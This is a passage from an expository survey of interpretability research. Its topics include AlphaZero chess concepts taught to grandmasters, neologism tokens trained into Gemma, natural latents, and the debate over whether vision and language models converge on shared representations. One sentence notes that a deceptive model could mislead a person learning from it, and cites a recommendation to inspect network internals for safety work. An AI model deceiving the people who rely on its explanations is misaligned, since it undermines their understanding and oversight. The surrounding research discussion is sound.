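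Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argued in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both teams had missed part of the structure. The network does use the matrices that Chughtai and colleagues identified, but it applies them to a small, fixed set of vectors, and each matrix only rearranges these vectors. In the main example, the matrices rearrange five evenly spaced vectors just as the shuffles rearrange the cards. This structure accounts for both the matrices and the sets.

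The researchers tested the explanations by trying to turn each into a proof of the network's accuracy. Running every input also establishes the accuracy, but a good explanation should allow a faster proof. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks trained on five-card shuffles, in a third of the time needed to run every input. They could get no useful guarantee from the two earlier explanations. This test doesn't depend on whether an explanation looks natural to a person. More than half of the networks still lack a strong guarantee, either because they work differently from the explanation or because the proof allows too much for small deviations from it.

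A mathematical account can therefore go wrong in the way Räz described for checklists, because the best formula researchers have tried may still be false. Mathematics is also a human vocabulary, and a poor choice within it can make a simple mechanism look complicated. A network multiplying modulo 113 seemed to need nearly every frequency, which suggested that its method was less interpretable than the one used for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this apparent complexity to researchers' use of frequencies suited to addition.

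The remedy is to write each number as a power of one fixed number. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are:

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3, modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Numbers can be multiplied modulo 7 by writing each nonzero number as a power of 3 and adding the exponents. For example, 2 and 6 have exponents 2 and 3, which add to 5. The fifth power of 3 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7, and so does 12, the product of 2 and 6. The exponents repeat after six steps, so multiplication becomes addition around a circle. When the researchers ordered the numbers by exponent, they found that the trained network used only a few frequencies and that its units fell into clear groups by frequency.

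## Teaching people machine concepts, 2022 to 2025

The network that multiplies modulo 113 looked complicated until researchers reordered the numbers, and anyone who learns the new order can follow the network's method. Been Kim of Google, first author of the work on concept activation vectors, made a broader proposal in *Beyond interpretability*, her 2022 keynote at the machine-learning conference ICLR. She argued that researchers should study AI systems as scientific objects and aim for a language that lets people learn from them.

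Kim pictures human and machine knowledge as two overlapping sets, H and M. The overlap is shared knowledge, H − M is knowledge only people have, and M − H is knowledge only machines have. AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022) reports that her example was AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a general concept may lie behind the move, but nobody has worked out what it is.

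One strong move doesn't prove that such a concept exists. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) list three possible sources of superhuman ability: computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people lack. They study the last two and call both "superhuman knowledge". Their version of M − H therefore includes new uses of familiar ideas as well as categories that people lack, although critics of human labels are mostly concerned with the categories.

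### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

Chess suits this research because players have named its concepts over centuries and a rating system measures how well people and programs play. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a prediction of the result. A search then uses these outputs to explore possible continuations.

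McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, first looked for overlap between human concepts and AlphaZero's. They treated a concept as a function that gives a number for each position, such as 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They wrote 116 of these functions and added parts of the scoring formula of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program. For each concept, they trained a separate probe for each layer at each of many stages of AlphaZero's training, using up to 100,000 positions from human games.

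The probes could recover many of the concepts, at least partly. Their accuracy was often low until about 32,000 training steps, then rose quickly. The piece values implied by AlphaZero's predictions also approached those in chess books. Material, the total value of a player's pieces, mattered early in training, while king safety and the mobility of the pieces mattered later. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, compared games from four stages of training before he saw the other results. He also thought that AlphaZero had learned about material first and king safety later.

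This is better evidence of a real overlap than similar findings in language models or image classifiers, which learn from data that people produced. AlphaZero and human players had only the game in common. But the probes tested only concepts that people supplied, and they show that the network's activations correlate with a concept, not that the network uses it. The probes' accuracy typically stopped rising about halfway through the network. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later layers either choose moves or compute features missing from their list. They tried an automatic method of splitting up the activations, but most of what it found in the later layers remains unexplained.

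Some human concepts became harder to read from AlphaZero's network as it improved. Stockfish's measure of threats, for example, became easier to read at first and then harder. Other mismatches had an ordinary explanation. In 12 of the positions with the largest errors, the probe rated White's chances higher than Stockfish did, and White could capture Black's queen in all 12. McGrath and colleagues think the network looks slightly ahead, which Stockfish's formula doesn't need to do because other parts of the program handle it.

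The set M also differs between versions of AlphaZero. In one standard opening, experts consider two of Black's replies equally good. Two of four training runs gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the alternative 86% to 89%. Some of what a network learns therefore depends on its training run and is not common to machines in general.

### Finding directions without names

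McGrath and colleagues ended by asking whether people could learn something new from AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues took up the question and defined a concept as a "unit of knowledge" that is useful and contains nothing irrelevant. In practice, they required that one player or program could teach the concept to another and so help the learner with a task. They didn't define concepts in terms of human words or examples that look alike.

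They started from positions in AlphaZero's own games where two versions of the program, one stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. Such positions are likely to involve something that AlphaZero learned late. From each position, the search produces a preferred sequence of moves and several worse ones. The researchers assumed that some concept explains the preference, and looked for a direction v that is higher along the preferred sequence:

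minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are a layer's activations after t moves of the preferred sequence and the worse one, respectively. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights in v, and keeping it small favours directions that use few units. For concepts that AlphaZero avoids, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

Suppose a layer has two units. After one move their activations are 2 and 4 in the preferred sequence, and 1 and 4 in the worse one. After two moves they are 4 and 3 in the preferred sequence, and 2 and 6 in the worse one. The first unit is higher in the preferred sequence both times, while the second is equal once and lower once, so the simplest suitable direction uses only the first unit. (Taken literally, the conditions also allow a direction whose weights are all zero, so a working version needs something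 to exclude it, such as a minimum gap.)

One position gives only a few conditions, which many directions could meet by accident, so the researchers compared the preferred sequence with worse alternatives that branch off at different moves. They also checked the approach on known concepts, using human labels. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that in one layer the conditions held for 99% of new examples of concepts about which pieces are on the board and 76% of new examples of Stockfish's concepts. Strengthening directions for known strategic themes also helped AlphaZero solve puzzles on those themes, so at least some directions affected its play.

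### Filtering for teachability and novelty

Most of the directions were useless for teaching, either because they applied to only one position or because another network could not learn from them. To test a direction, Schut and colleagues collected positions where it met the conditions and called these positions prototypes. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. The researchers trained it to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the others.

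The researchers also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, because any lesson from a stronger player might help. Those students improved much less on the concept's test positions. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes improved a student as much as 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations of self-play. Testing candidate concepts this way eliminated 97.6% of them.

The second filter was for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. In layer 19, the activations from AlphaZero's games varied along 8,269 independent directions, and those from human games along 7,857. To score a candidate, they tried to rebuild it from k directions taken from each set:

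novelty = (error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games)

They kept a candidate only if its score was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of those that had passed the first filter. Of every 1,000 original candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

The filters test whether a concept is useful to another network and how it compares with human play, instead of whether it is semantically coherent. But the novelty score measures what people play, which may differ from what they know. A grandmaster might understand an idea but rarely have a chance to use it. The teachability test uses an earlier version of the teacher as its student, so it can't show that a person would learn from the same examples.

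### Four grandmasters

For the human test, the researchers recruited Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all of whom have held world titles. Each player studied a different set of three or four concepts. Before any teaching, they solved four puzzles per concept. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations and commented on them. Finally, they solved new puzzles drawn from the same concepts. The researchers did not name the concepts or tell the players which puzzles shared a concept.

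An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published scores don't identify the players.

| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(Schut and colleagues list the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would fit 7 of 16.) Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about once in 18 tries.

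The researchers report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, eight gains, three zeros and two losses, all whole numbers adding up to 11, can't give a standard error much below 0.32. There was probably still an improvement, but the evidence for it is weaker than the reported standard error suggests.

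A larger problem is that the grandmasters had no control group. The second set of puzzles may have been easier by chance. The players may also have learned that AlphaZero's answer is often a quiet, surprising move, rather than any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players at this level are less susceptible because they already look for such moves. A second group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions for other concepts before taking the same final test, as was done with the student networks.

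The scoring could understate what players had learned, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another, which counted as wrong. The researchers present the study as a proof of concept, and it supports little more than that. Four of the world's best players improved on concepts that had already passed a teachability test, which is weak evidence that people can learn every machine concept.

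### What the players may have learned

After studying one concept, one grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. In one of the early puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but Black's pawn has advanced and left the king less protected. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, whereas the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved.

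In another puzzle for this concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move that prepared a pawn advance in front of its own king. The grandmaster called the queen move useful but the pawn advance "not natural". Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics to improve a position and restrict the opponent, but they admit that what the examples have in common may not be immediately clear. A researcher who judged the direction by these examples might therefore have discarded it. Two correct answers out of four are only slight evidence that the player had grasped the concept.

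Another concept involved valuing space and active pieces over material. One player found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but rejected its move in a later one because the opponent could keep extra material. The researchers suspect that AlphaZero often applies familiar ideas at different times than people do. It gives less weight to material and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. If so, the study is mostly about new combinations of human concepts, which are less foreign to people than the diagram of two sets might suggest.

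Some of the differences may arise because AlphaZero isn't rewarded for winning quickly and plays as if its opponent were perfect, while a person with limited time and energy may sensibly choose a simpler move. The researchers also point out that any description in words will resemble existing concepts, since the words already have meanings. They therefore taught with puzzles, which didn't require a shared language.

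### New words for a fixed model

Hewitt and colleagues, who argue for neologisms, or new words, do try to build such a language. They argue that a good word has a useful level of detail. A word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table would hardly ever apply, while "thing" applies to everything and tells the listener very little. Similarly, a complete account of a network's computation is too specific, and a test of outputs alone tells us too little. People can also combine words, as in "houseboat" and "courthouse", so a new word can be useful in sentences that nobody planned for.

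A new label may also reduce confirmation bias, since an unfamiliar name for the "sentiment neuron" would remind researchers that they still have to find out what it represents. None of these studies measured this effect.

The researchers teach a language model a new word by adding a token to its vocabulary. They train only the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, so the model processes prompts without the new word exactly as before.

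Each training example has a prompt containing the word, a chosen response and a rejected one. Training adjusts the embedding to make the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. In early experiments, this sometimes made both responses less likely and degraded the model's text, so the researchers added a term that rewards raising the probability of the chosen response itself.

Their first word was for length. They took requests such as "Ensure that the response is between 600 and 1,000 words" and replaced "Ensure" with the new token. The chosen responses had the right length, and the rejected ones were a larger model's first attempts. In their test, the small model Gemma never met the length limits when the prompt used "Ensure", but it met them much more often with the new token. With the new token, it lengthened a tiramisu recipe partly by adding tips and troubleshooting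 advice.

The second word was for diversity. The researchers asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9 and calculated its chance of finding a randomly chosen target. Ten random guesses would succeed 69% of the time:

1 − (8/9)¹⁰ ≈ 0.69

Gemma usually guessed 5 or 7, so even with 100 guesses it would find the target only about 20% of the time. A model that guessed only those two numbers would find two of the nine possible targets, or 22%. The new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied and greatly improved its chances.

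Both words teach a human concept to a machine, while only the third experiment goes in the other direction, from machine to human. Gemma scored seven of its own responses to each request from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained a word for "good" on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. When they asked for "extremely good" responses with this word, Gemma rated the results 3.8 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones. Gemma wrote the good recipe in effusive language and refused to write a bad one. People could learn from this that Gemma tends to rate refusals poorly, but the researchers did not test whether anyone could predict its ratings.

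### Asking the model what the word means

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) followed up with a later version of Gemma in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They trained new words for seven kinds of answer, such as short, flattering or wrong ones, and asked the model to explain the words. Training had shown the model examples of wrong answers but no description of them, yet it described the word for wrong answers as meaning "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

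A model can invent an explanation, so the researchers checked each one by what they call plug-in evaluation. They replaced the new word in the prompt with the model's description and measured the effect on its answers:

gap closed = (result − normal result) / (result in training examples − normal result)

For instance, Gemma's answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples for single-sentence answers averaged 1.2, so a prompt that lowers the average to 22 closes about half the gap. Another model, Gemini, wrote the descriptions in the table by summarizing Gemma's answers to twelve questions about each word.

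| Kind of answer | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions often work nearly as well as the words, which is good evidence that they contain instructions the model can follow, but weaker evidence that they define the words accurately. For example, the description for wrong answers is an instruction to give random words or incomplete sentences, and when the model follows it, the answers are even worse than the training examples.

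Some synonyms worked although they looked odd. When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word it had been trained on for single-sentence answers, one of its suggestions was "lack". When they added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions, Gemma's average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Gemini had never been trained on Gemma's new word, so "lack" must have already had this effect on it. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms.

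It is less certain how strange these synonyms are, because the researchers judged this themselves and did not ask other people what a "lack answer" might be. Some people might guess that it lacks detail, just as people could often guess the labels that image classifiers gave to nonsense pictures.

The synonyms also seem to reflect how training began, perhaps as much as what the model learned. Each new word started with the embedding of an existing word that the researchers considered neutral. The word for short answers started as "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. The words for flattery and for frequent use of "like" both started as "single", and their synonyms included "unique" and "solitary".

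Even "accurate" closed 27% of the gap for short answers, shortening answers from 787 words to about 600. Part of any synonym's effect may therefore come from asking for a particular kind of answer, whatever the word. This can't be the whole explanation, because "record" had no effect on the number of sentences, while "lack" closed 65% of the gap in sentence count. Testing many unrelated words in the same phrase would show how unusual the effect of "lack" is.

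### Control without understanding

A person can use a word to control a model without understanding the word. In one experiment in the follow-up, Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. This is a machine concept in the strict sense, since Gemini's calculations define it. Five examples in the prompt made Gemma produce such answers 28% of the time, and the new word raised this to 67%. The experiment gives people no rule for recognising these answers themselves.

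Supporters of new words accept part of the objection. In their original argument, Hewitt and colleagues say that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. They still count a word as a success if people can use it to communicate something useful, such as to control the model. This is a reasonable test of whether a word is useful, but it can't show that a person has learned a machine concept.

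*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) offers a better test of whether a person has learned a machine concept. In agentic interpretability, a language model helps a user understand it through conversation, tracking what the user knows and adapting its explanations. A model might give examples of a chess concept, quiz the user, and use the mistakes to choose the next example. To measure learning, researchers show the user new examples, ask which category the machine would put them in, and compare these predictions with the machine's answers.

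Suppose a model rates 100 new responses as good or bad, and a user would give the same rating to 70 of them. After a conversation, the user has learned that the model tends to rate flowery language as good, and predicts 85 of its ratings correctly. The 30 responses on which the user and the model disagree are the most informative. If the user now predicts the model's rating on 20 of those, they have learned something about the model's category that their own idea of "good" did not provide.

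The grandmasters took a less direct test, since a strong player could find AlphaZero's move for reasons unrelated to the concept. In a stricter test, they would see a mix of new positions from several concepts and identify those that belonged to the one they had studied. The direction in AlphaZero's network would determine the right answers. When researchers can't query a machine's category this way, Kim and colleagues suggest measuring performance on a task, such as whether a player's rating rises. They acknowledge a similar difficulty when the goal is to make a model behave better, because a test of success may measure only the model's improvement.

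Conversation is limited as a teaching method because models often can't explain their own behavior, just as native speakers can use grammar that they can't explain. A deceptive model could also mislead its student, so Kim and colleagues recommend inspecting a network's internals directly for high-stakes safety work. Even with an honest model, tests on people are slow and expensive, and students differ in what they already know.

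Kim and colleagues therefore suggest using language models in place of human students during development. This could help find unclear or incomplete explanations, but it would be a poor final test. Gemini responded to "lack" without any teaching, and its success does not show whether a person would understand the word.

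## Whether human and machine categories converge, 2021 to 2026

Teaching people machine concepts is worthwhile only if machines have concepts that people lack. But there are good reasons to expect that people already have most of a capable network's categories.

One reason to expect convergence is that the world itself may favour some categories. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but its angle is enough to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which John Wentworth put forward in 2021, holds that most physical systems are like this, with a short summary containing nearly all the information relevant to things far away. It adds that people's everyday concepts are such summaries, and that a wide variety of minds and machines will come to use roughly the same ones. If the hypothesis is right, a network that predicts the world well will probably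 have something close to the human concept of "tree".

These claims could fail separately. A system might have several good summaries, and people might use one while machines use another. Human cultures and scientific schools already divide some subjects into different categories. The hypothesis is more plausible for "tree" than for "justice", which may depend on human instincts and history as much as on anything a machine could observe.

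### When concepts must translate

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove that one agent's concepts must translate into another's under certain conditions. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Each variable must account for everything that connects X₁ with X₂. Alice's variable, Λ, is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

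P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0

The first condition is that once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. The second is that either observation alone leaves no uncertainty (H) about Λ. In a gas at equilibrium, temperature meets both conditions, at least approximately, for two widely separated regions. The temperature can be determined from either region, and once it is known, the details of one region give no further information about the other.

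Suppose two envelopes each hold a card. The cards always have the same colour, but each has its own random digit. Colour is a natural latent here, and it is the concept Alice uses. Bob might use a clumsier variable, such as the colour plus the digit on the first card, but any variable that explains why the cards match must determine the colour. Alice's concept can therefore always be recovered from his.

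Wentworth and Lorell also show that no weaker conditions would guarantee this. Bob could use the whole contents of either envelope as his variable, so Alice's concept has to be readable from each envelope alone. Many useful concepts are not. For example, the bias of a loaded die explains why its rolls are related, but a single roll doesn't reveal the bias.

This is the most precise argument for shared categories, but it relies on strong assumptions. Alice and Bob must already agree in their predictions and on how to divide the world into parts. A network that predicts protein shapes better than biologists do violates the first assumption. The guarantee also covers only natural latents. Bob can recover the colour from his variable, but Alice can't recover his digit from hers, so a machine could have all of our natural concepts and many others. And the proof shows only that Bob's variable contains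 the information, which might still be hard to extract.

### The argument from human text

Another reason language models might share our categories is that people wrote most of the text they learn from. Predicting the next word partly means predicting what a person would call something. If people call both huskies and poodles "dogs" and write similar things about them, a model that groups the two will predict better than one that doesn't. The same applies to image models that learn from captions.

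This argument is strong for categories that affect which words people choose. But a model can also learn other categories, because text has regularities that its writers never think about, such as the running count of characters that Claude uses to place line breaks. The argument also can't explain why AlphaZero, which saw no human games, came to represent material and king safety, a result that fits the natural abstraction hypothesis better.

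### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks with different tasks and data, including some trained only on images and some trained only on text, are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are both shadows of the same world, so a network that gets good enough at predicting either should end up modelling that world.

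They expect this for three reasons. The more tasks a network has to do, the fewer representations will work for all of them. If there is a best representation, a larger network is more likely to find it. Training also tends to favour simple solutions, which should keep large networks from settling on different complicated ones.

Huh and colleagues work this out for an idealised world in which every event has exactly one picture and one description. A network learns to tell whether two observations, a and b, occurred close together in time. The similarity it learns is, up to a constant,

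log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))]

If a and b each occur in 10% of short time windows, they would occur together in 1% by chance. If they occur together in 4%, the similarity is log 4, or about 1.4. Counting pictures gives the same frequencies as counting descriptions, so an image network and a text network would learn the same similarities.

Real pictures and their descriptions don't contain exactly the same information. Huh and colleagues ask how words could convey the experience of a total solar eclipse, or how a picture could convey a belief in free speech. They therefore expect the amount of information two networks' inputs share to limit how closely the networks agree.

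"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (2024) measured agreement between vision and language models by giving 1,024 Wikipedia images to the vision models and the matching captions to the language models. For each image and its caption, it found the ten nearest neighbours in each model and calculated the share that the two models had in common. With three neighbours instead of ten, a vision model might place a lighthouse nearest to a harbour, a windmill and a church tower, while a language model places the lighthouse caption nearest to those for the harbour, the windmill and a ferry. Two of the three neighbours match, so the score is about 0.67.

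Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16, meaning they shared about 1.6 neighbours out of ten. The expected number is 0.1 by chance and ten for identical arrangements. Huh and colleagues left open whether this shows strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with most of the difference still unexplained.

### Recalibrating the scores

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some of the apparent convergence came from the size of the models. Some similarity scores rise when a layer has more units, even if the two models have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 30 layers each require 900 comparisons, so the best match may score high by chance.

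Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions, so that each image had the wrong one, and repeating the whole analysis many times. They took the score that only 5% of results exceed as the new zero:

calibrated score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

A negative result counts as zero. Suppose a small pair of models scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30, and a large pair scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.42. The calibrated scores are both about 0.14, so the large pair's apparent advantage disappears.

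They recalculated the scores for 204 pairs of vision and language models. The table gives the correlation between each score and the language model's ability.

| Measure | What it compares | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | The similarities among all items | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | The overall shape, after rotating one set of points to fit the other | 0.89 | 0.39 |
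| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which items are closest to each other | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The trend towards global agreement between models largely disappeared. Models still showed a trend towards placing the same items near each other, though the distances between those items differed from model to model. Gröger and colleagues proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on these local neighbourhoods but not on one overall structure.

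Other researchers dispute how far this narrows the claim. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the global measures also depend on distances, which the neighbour measure ignores. For each model, it takes the shortest set of links that joins all 1,024 items into one network, a global structure, and counts how many links two models share. This agreement survived the correction and generally rose with model size. When the links also had to match in length, agreement fell and the rise with size flattened, both globally and among near neighbours. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that even corrected CKA keeps a trend in the same direction at some layers when the data are prepared in the original way, and so treats global convergence as an open question.

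The loss of exact distances matters less to the dispute about human labels than it may seem, because a category depends mainly on which things belong together. The models agree on that to some extent.

### Broad categories and fine distinctions

How much vision and language models agree depends on how fine the distinctions are. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Back into Plato's Cave* that an item's ten nearest neighbours out of 1,024 are the closest 1%, which is a loose standard of similarity. In a small collection, the best match for a photograph of a car may be the only other car, and both models will pick it. Among millions of items, a vision model may pick a car in the same pose while a language model picks a caption about the same make of car.

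When Koepke and colleagues increased the collection from 1,024 to 15 million items, agreement between an image model and a language model about each item's ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Part of this drop comes from the test, because matching ten neighbours is a much stricter standard in a larger collection, as *From Plato to Aristotle* also notes. But agreement between two vision models or two language models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 under the same standard. Agreement between image and language models about the nearest 1% of items was also stable. Image and language models seem to share broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently.

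Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words, so the difference isn't just due to details that captions leave out. The difference is also only partial, since within single ImageNet classes, agreement between image and language models was still 77% to 85% of the agreement between vision models.

Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer follow the original trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, traced much of this to poor captions. With detailed captions written by people, the correlation between a model's general knowledge and its agreement with a vision model was 0.66, compared with 0.46 for Wikipedia's captions. It was still 0.59 after they shortened the detailed captions to a tenth of their length. Mathematical skill did not correlate significantly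 with agreement.

With good captions, agreement between image and text models exceeded 0.3, compared with about 0.5 between models of the same kind. About 100 dimensions captured most of this agreement, although the language models had between 1,536 and 5,120. Herbst and colleagues suggest that the remainder is noise or specific to images or text. Koepke and colleagues found that each model arranges the remainder consistently, so it isn't all noise. If networks have categories that people lack, the remainder is one place to look for them.

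### Why agreement between models is not agreement with people

None of these scores compares a network with a person. Suppose two networks both place dolphins closer to sharks than to cows, because dolphins and sharks have similar shapes and surroundings. The networks match each other, but a person who groups animals by kinship would put the dolphin with the cow. This happens in practice with adversarial examples, where networks with different designs respond similarly to faint patterns that people can't see.

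Networks may also develop similar representations because people build them in similar ways. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.864 between untrained language models and only 0.612 between trained ones, which shows that a high score can come from a shared design. The lower score for trained models doesn't necessarily mean that training makes categories diverge, since untrained models may be alike simply because they haven't learned anything that would make them differ. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the evidence for convergence fits a weaker claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures, whether or not these match reality.

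Some of the evidence compares models with people. Huh and colleagues found that language models trained only on text arrange colours much as people perceive them, and that counting which colours appear together in photographs gives a similar arrangement. This is good evidence that human perception, text and images can lead to the same structure, though people write a great deal about colour. Huh and colleagues also warn that developers often aim for systems that think like people, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

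### The odd one out

A direct comparison requires a task that people and networks can both do. In the odd-one-out task, a participant sees three objects and picks the one least like the others. The third object changes what counts as similar. In a set with a fire engine, a tomato and a cucumber go together. If a cricket ball replaces the cucumber, the tomato might be the odd one out.

*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, by Florian Mahner and colleagues, uses 4.7 million choices in which people picked the odd one out of three objects, drawn from a set of 1,854. The researchers derived the same kind of choice from VGG-16, an image classifier. For any three images, they computed the dot product of each pair's activations in the network's second-to-last layer. They counted the pair with the highest dot product as the most similar and the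 remaining image as the odd one out. They collected 20 million such choices over 24,102 photographs of the same objects.

They then looked for a small set of dimensions that would predict the choices. Each object gets a list of numbers, none negative and most close to zero, which state how strongly it has each property. In the usual form of this method, the probability that objects i and j go together, leaving out k, is

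exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ · xₖ) + exp(xⱼ · xₖ)]

where xᵢ is the list for object i. Training starts from random numbers and adjusts them until the predictions fit the choices. Nobody supplies the properties, and people name them afterwards by looking at the objects with the highest values.

A person and a network can have the same properties but use them differently, as in a hypothetical case where both have the dimensions "food" and "red".

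| | Tomato (food, red) | Cucumber (food, red) | Fire engine (food, red) | Most likely odd one out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 2, 0.5 | 2, 0 | 0, 0.5 | Fire engine (96%) |
| Network | 0.5, 2 | 0.5, 0 | 0, 2 | Cucumber (96%) |

The analysis produced 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network. Many of the network's dimensions were easy to name, including some for food, technology, and round, boxy and tube-like shapes. A network that relied on texture alone would not have the shape dimensions. Two experts rated each dimension, and their ratings showed that people relied more on meaning, while the network relied more on visual or mixed dimensions, such as "green and organic". The network's dimensions were also harder to interpret overall than people's. The same visual bias appeared in four other image networks, and in a separate check that replaced the experts' ratings with a language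 model's representation of meaning.

Networks that learn from language come closer to human categories. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2025), Du and colleagues put the same kind of question to a language model and to a multimodal model, which takes images as well as text. From 4.7 million answers about the same 1,854 objects, they extracted 66 dimensions for each model. Most of the dimensions were interpretable, and they grouped objects into clusters much like the human ones. The dimensions also matched patterns of activity in brain regions that respond to faces, bodies and places. Du and colleagues concluded that the models' representations share important features with people's but are not identical to them. However, the dimensions come from the models' answers to questions, and a model could answer as people would while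 using other categories for other purposes.

### Compression and typical birds

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), by Shani and colleagues, asks whether language models draw categories for the same reasons people do. Any set of categories trades detail for simplicity. Eight equally common animals take 3 bits to tell apart, but if we sort them into two groups of four and record only the group, 1 bit is enough. The cost is that we then treat a robin and a penguin alike. The researchers scored this trade-off roughly as

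cost = bits needed to record the category + β × (spread within each category)

where β sets how much lost detail matters. They compared groups formed from the representations in dozens of language models with categories from classic psychology experiments.

The models' groups matched the human categories well above chance, but the models were much worse at capturing typicality, such as people's sense that a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. By the study's measure, the models' groups also compressed information more efficiently than the human categories did. Shani and colleagues concluded that language models compress aggressively, while people keep more nuance because they need categories for many purposes. The comparison may favour the models, since groups formed from a model's own representations tend to have little spread when measured in those representations. Still,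 Koepke and colleagues found a similar pattern between images and text, with agreement about broad categories and much less about the order within them.

### Training models towards human judgements

Researchers can try to adjust a network whose similarities differ from people's. Lukas Muttenthaler, who also worked on the odd-one-out comparison with VGG-16, did this with colleagues in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025). They argue that people organise concepts at several levels, from fine distinctions to broad ones such as living and non-living, and that vision models don't capture all of these levels. They trained a teacher model to imitate human odd-one-out choices, then used it to adjust other vision models.

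The adjusted models matched people better on a range of similarity tasks, including new ones with questions at several levels. They also did better on several standard machine-learning tests and with unfamiliar images. This gives some support to the natural abstraction hypothesis, because human categories would be unlikely to help with such tests if they were arbitrary. But it also shows that ordinary training had not produced those categories. Once a model has learned from human judgements, its agreement with people is no longer evidence that networks arrive at human categories independently.

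### Objects that people chose

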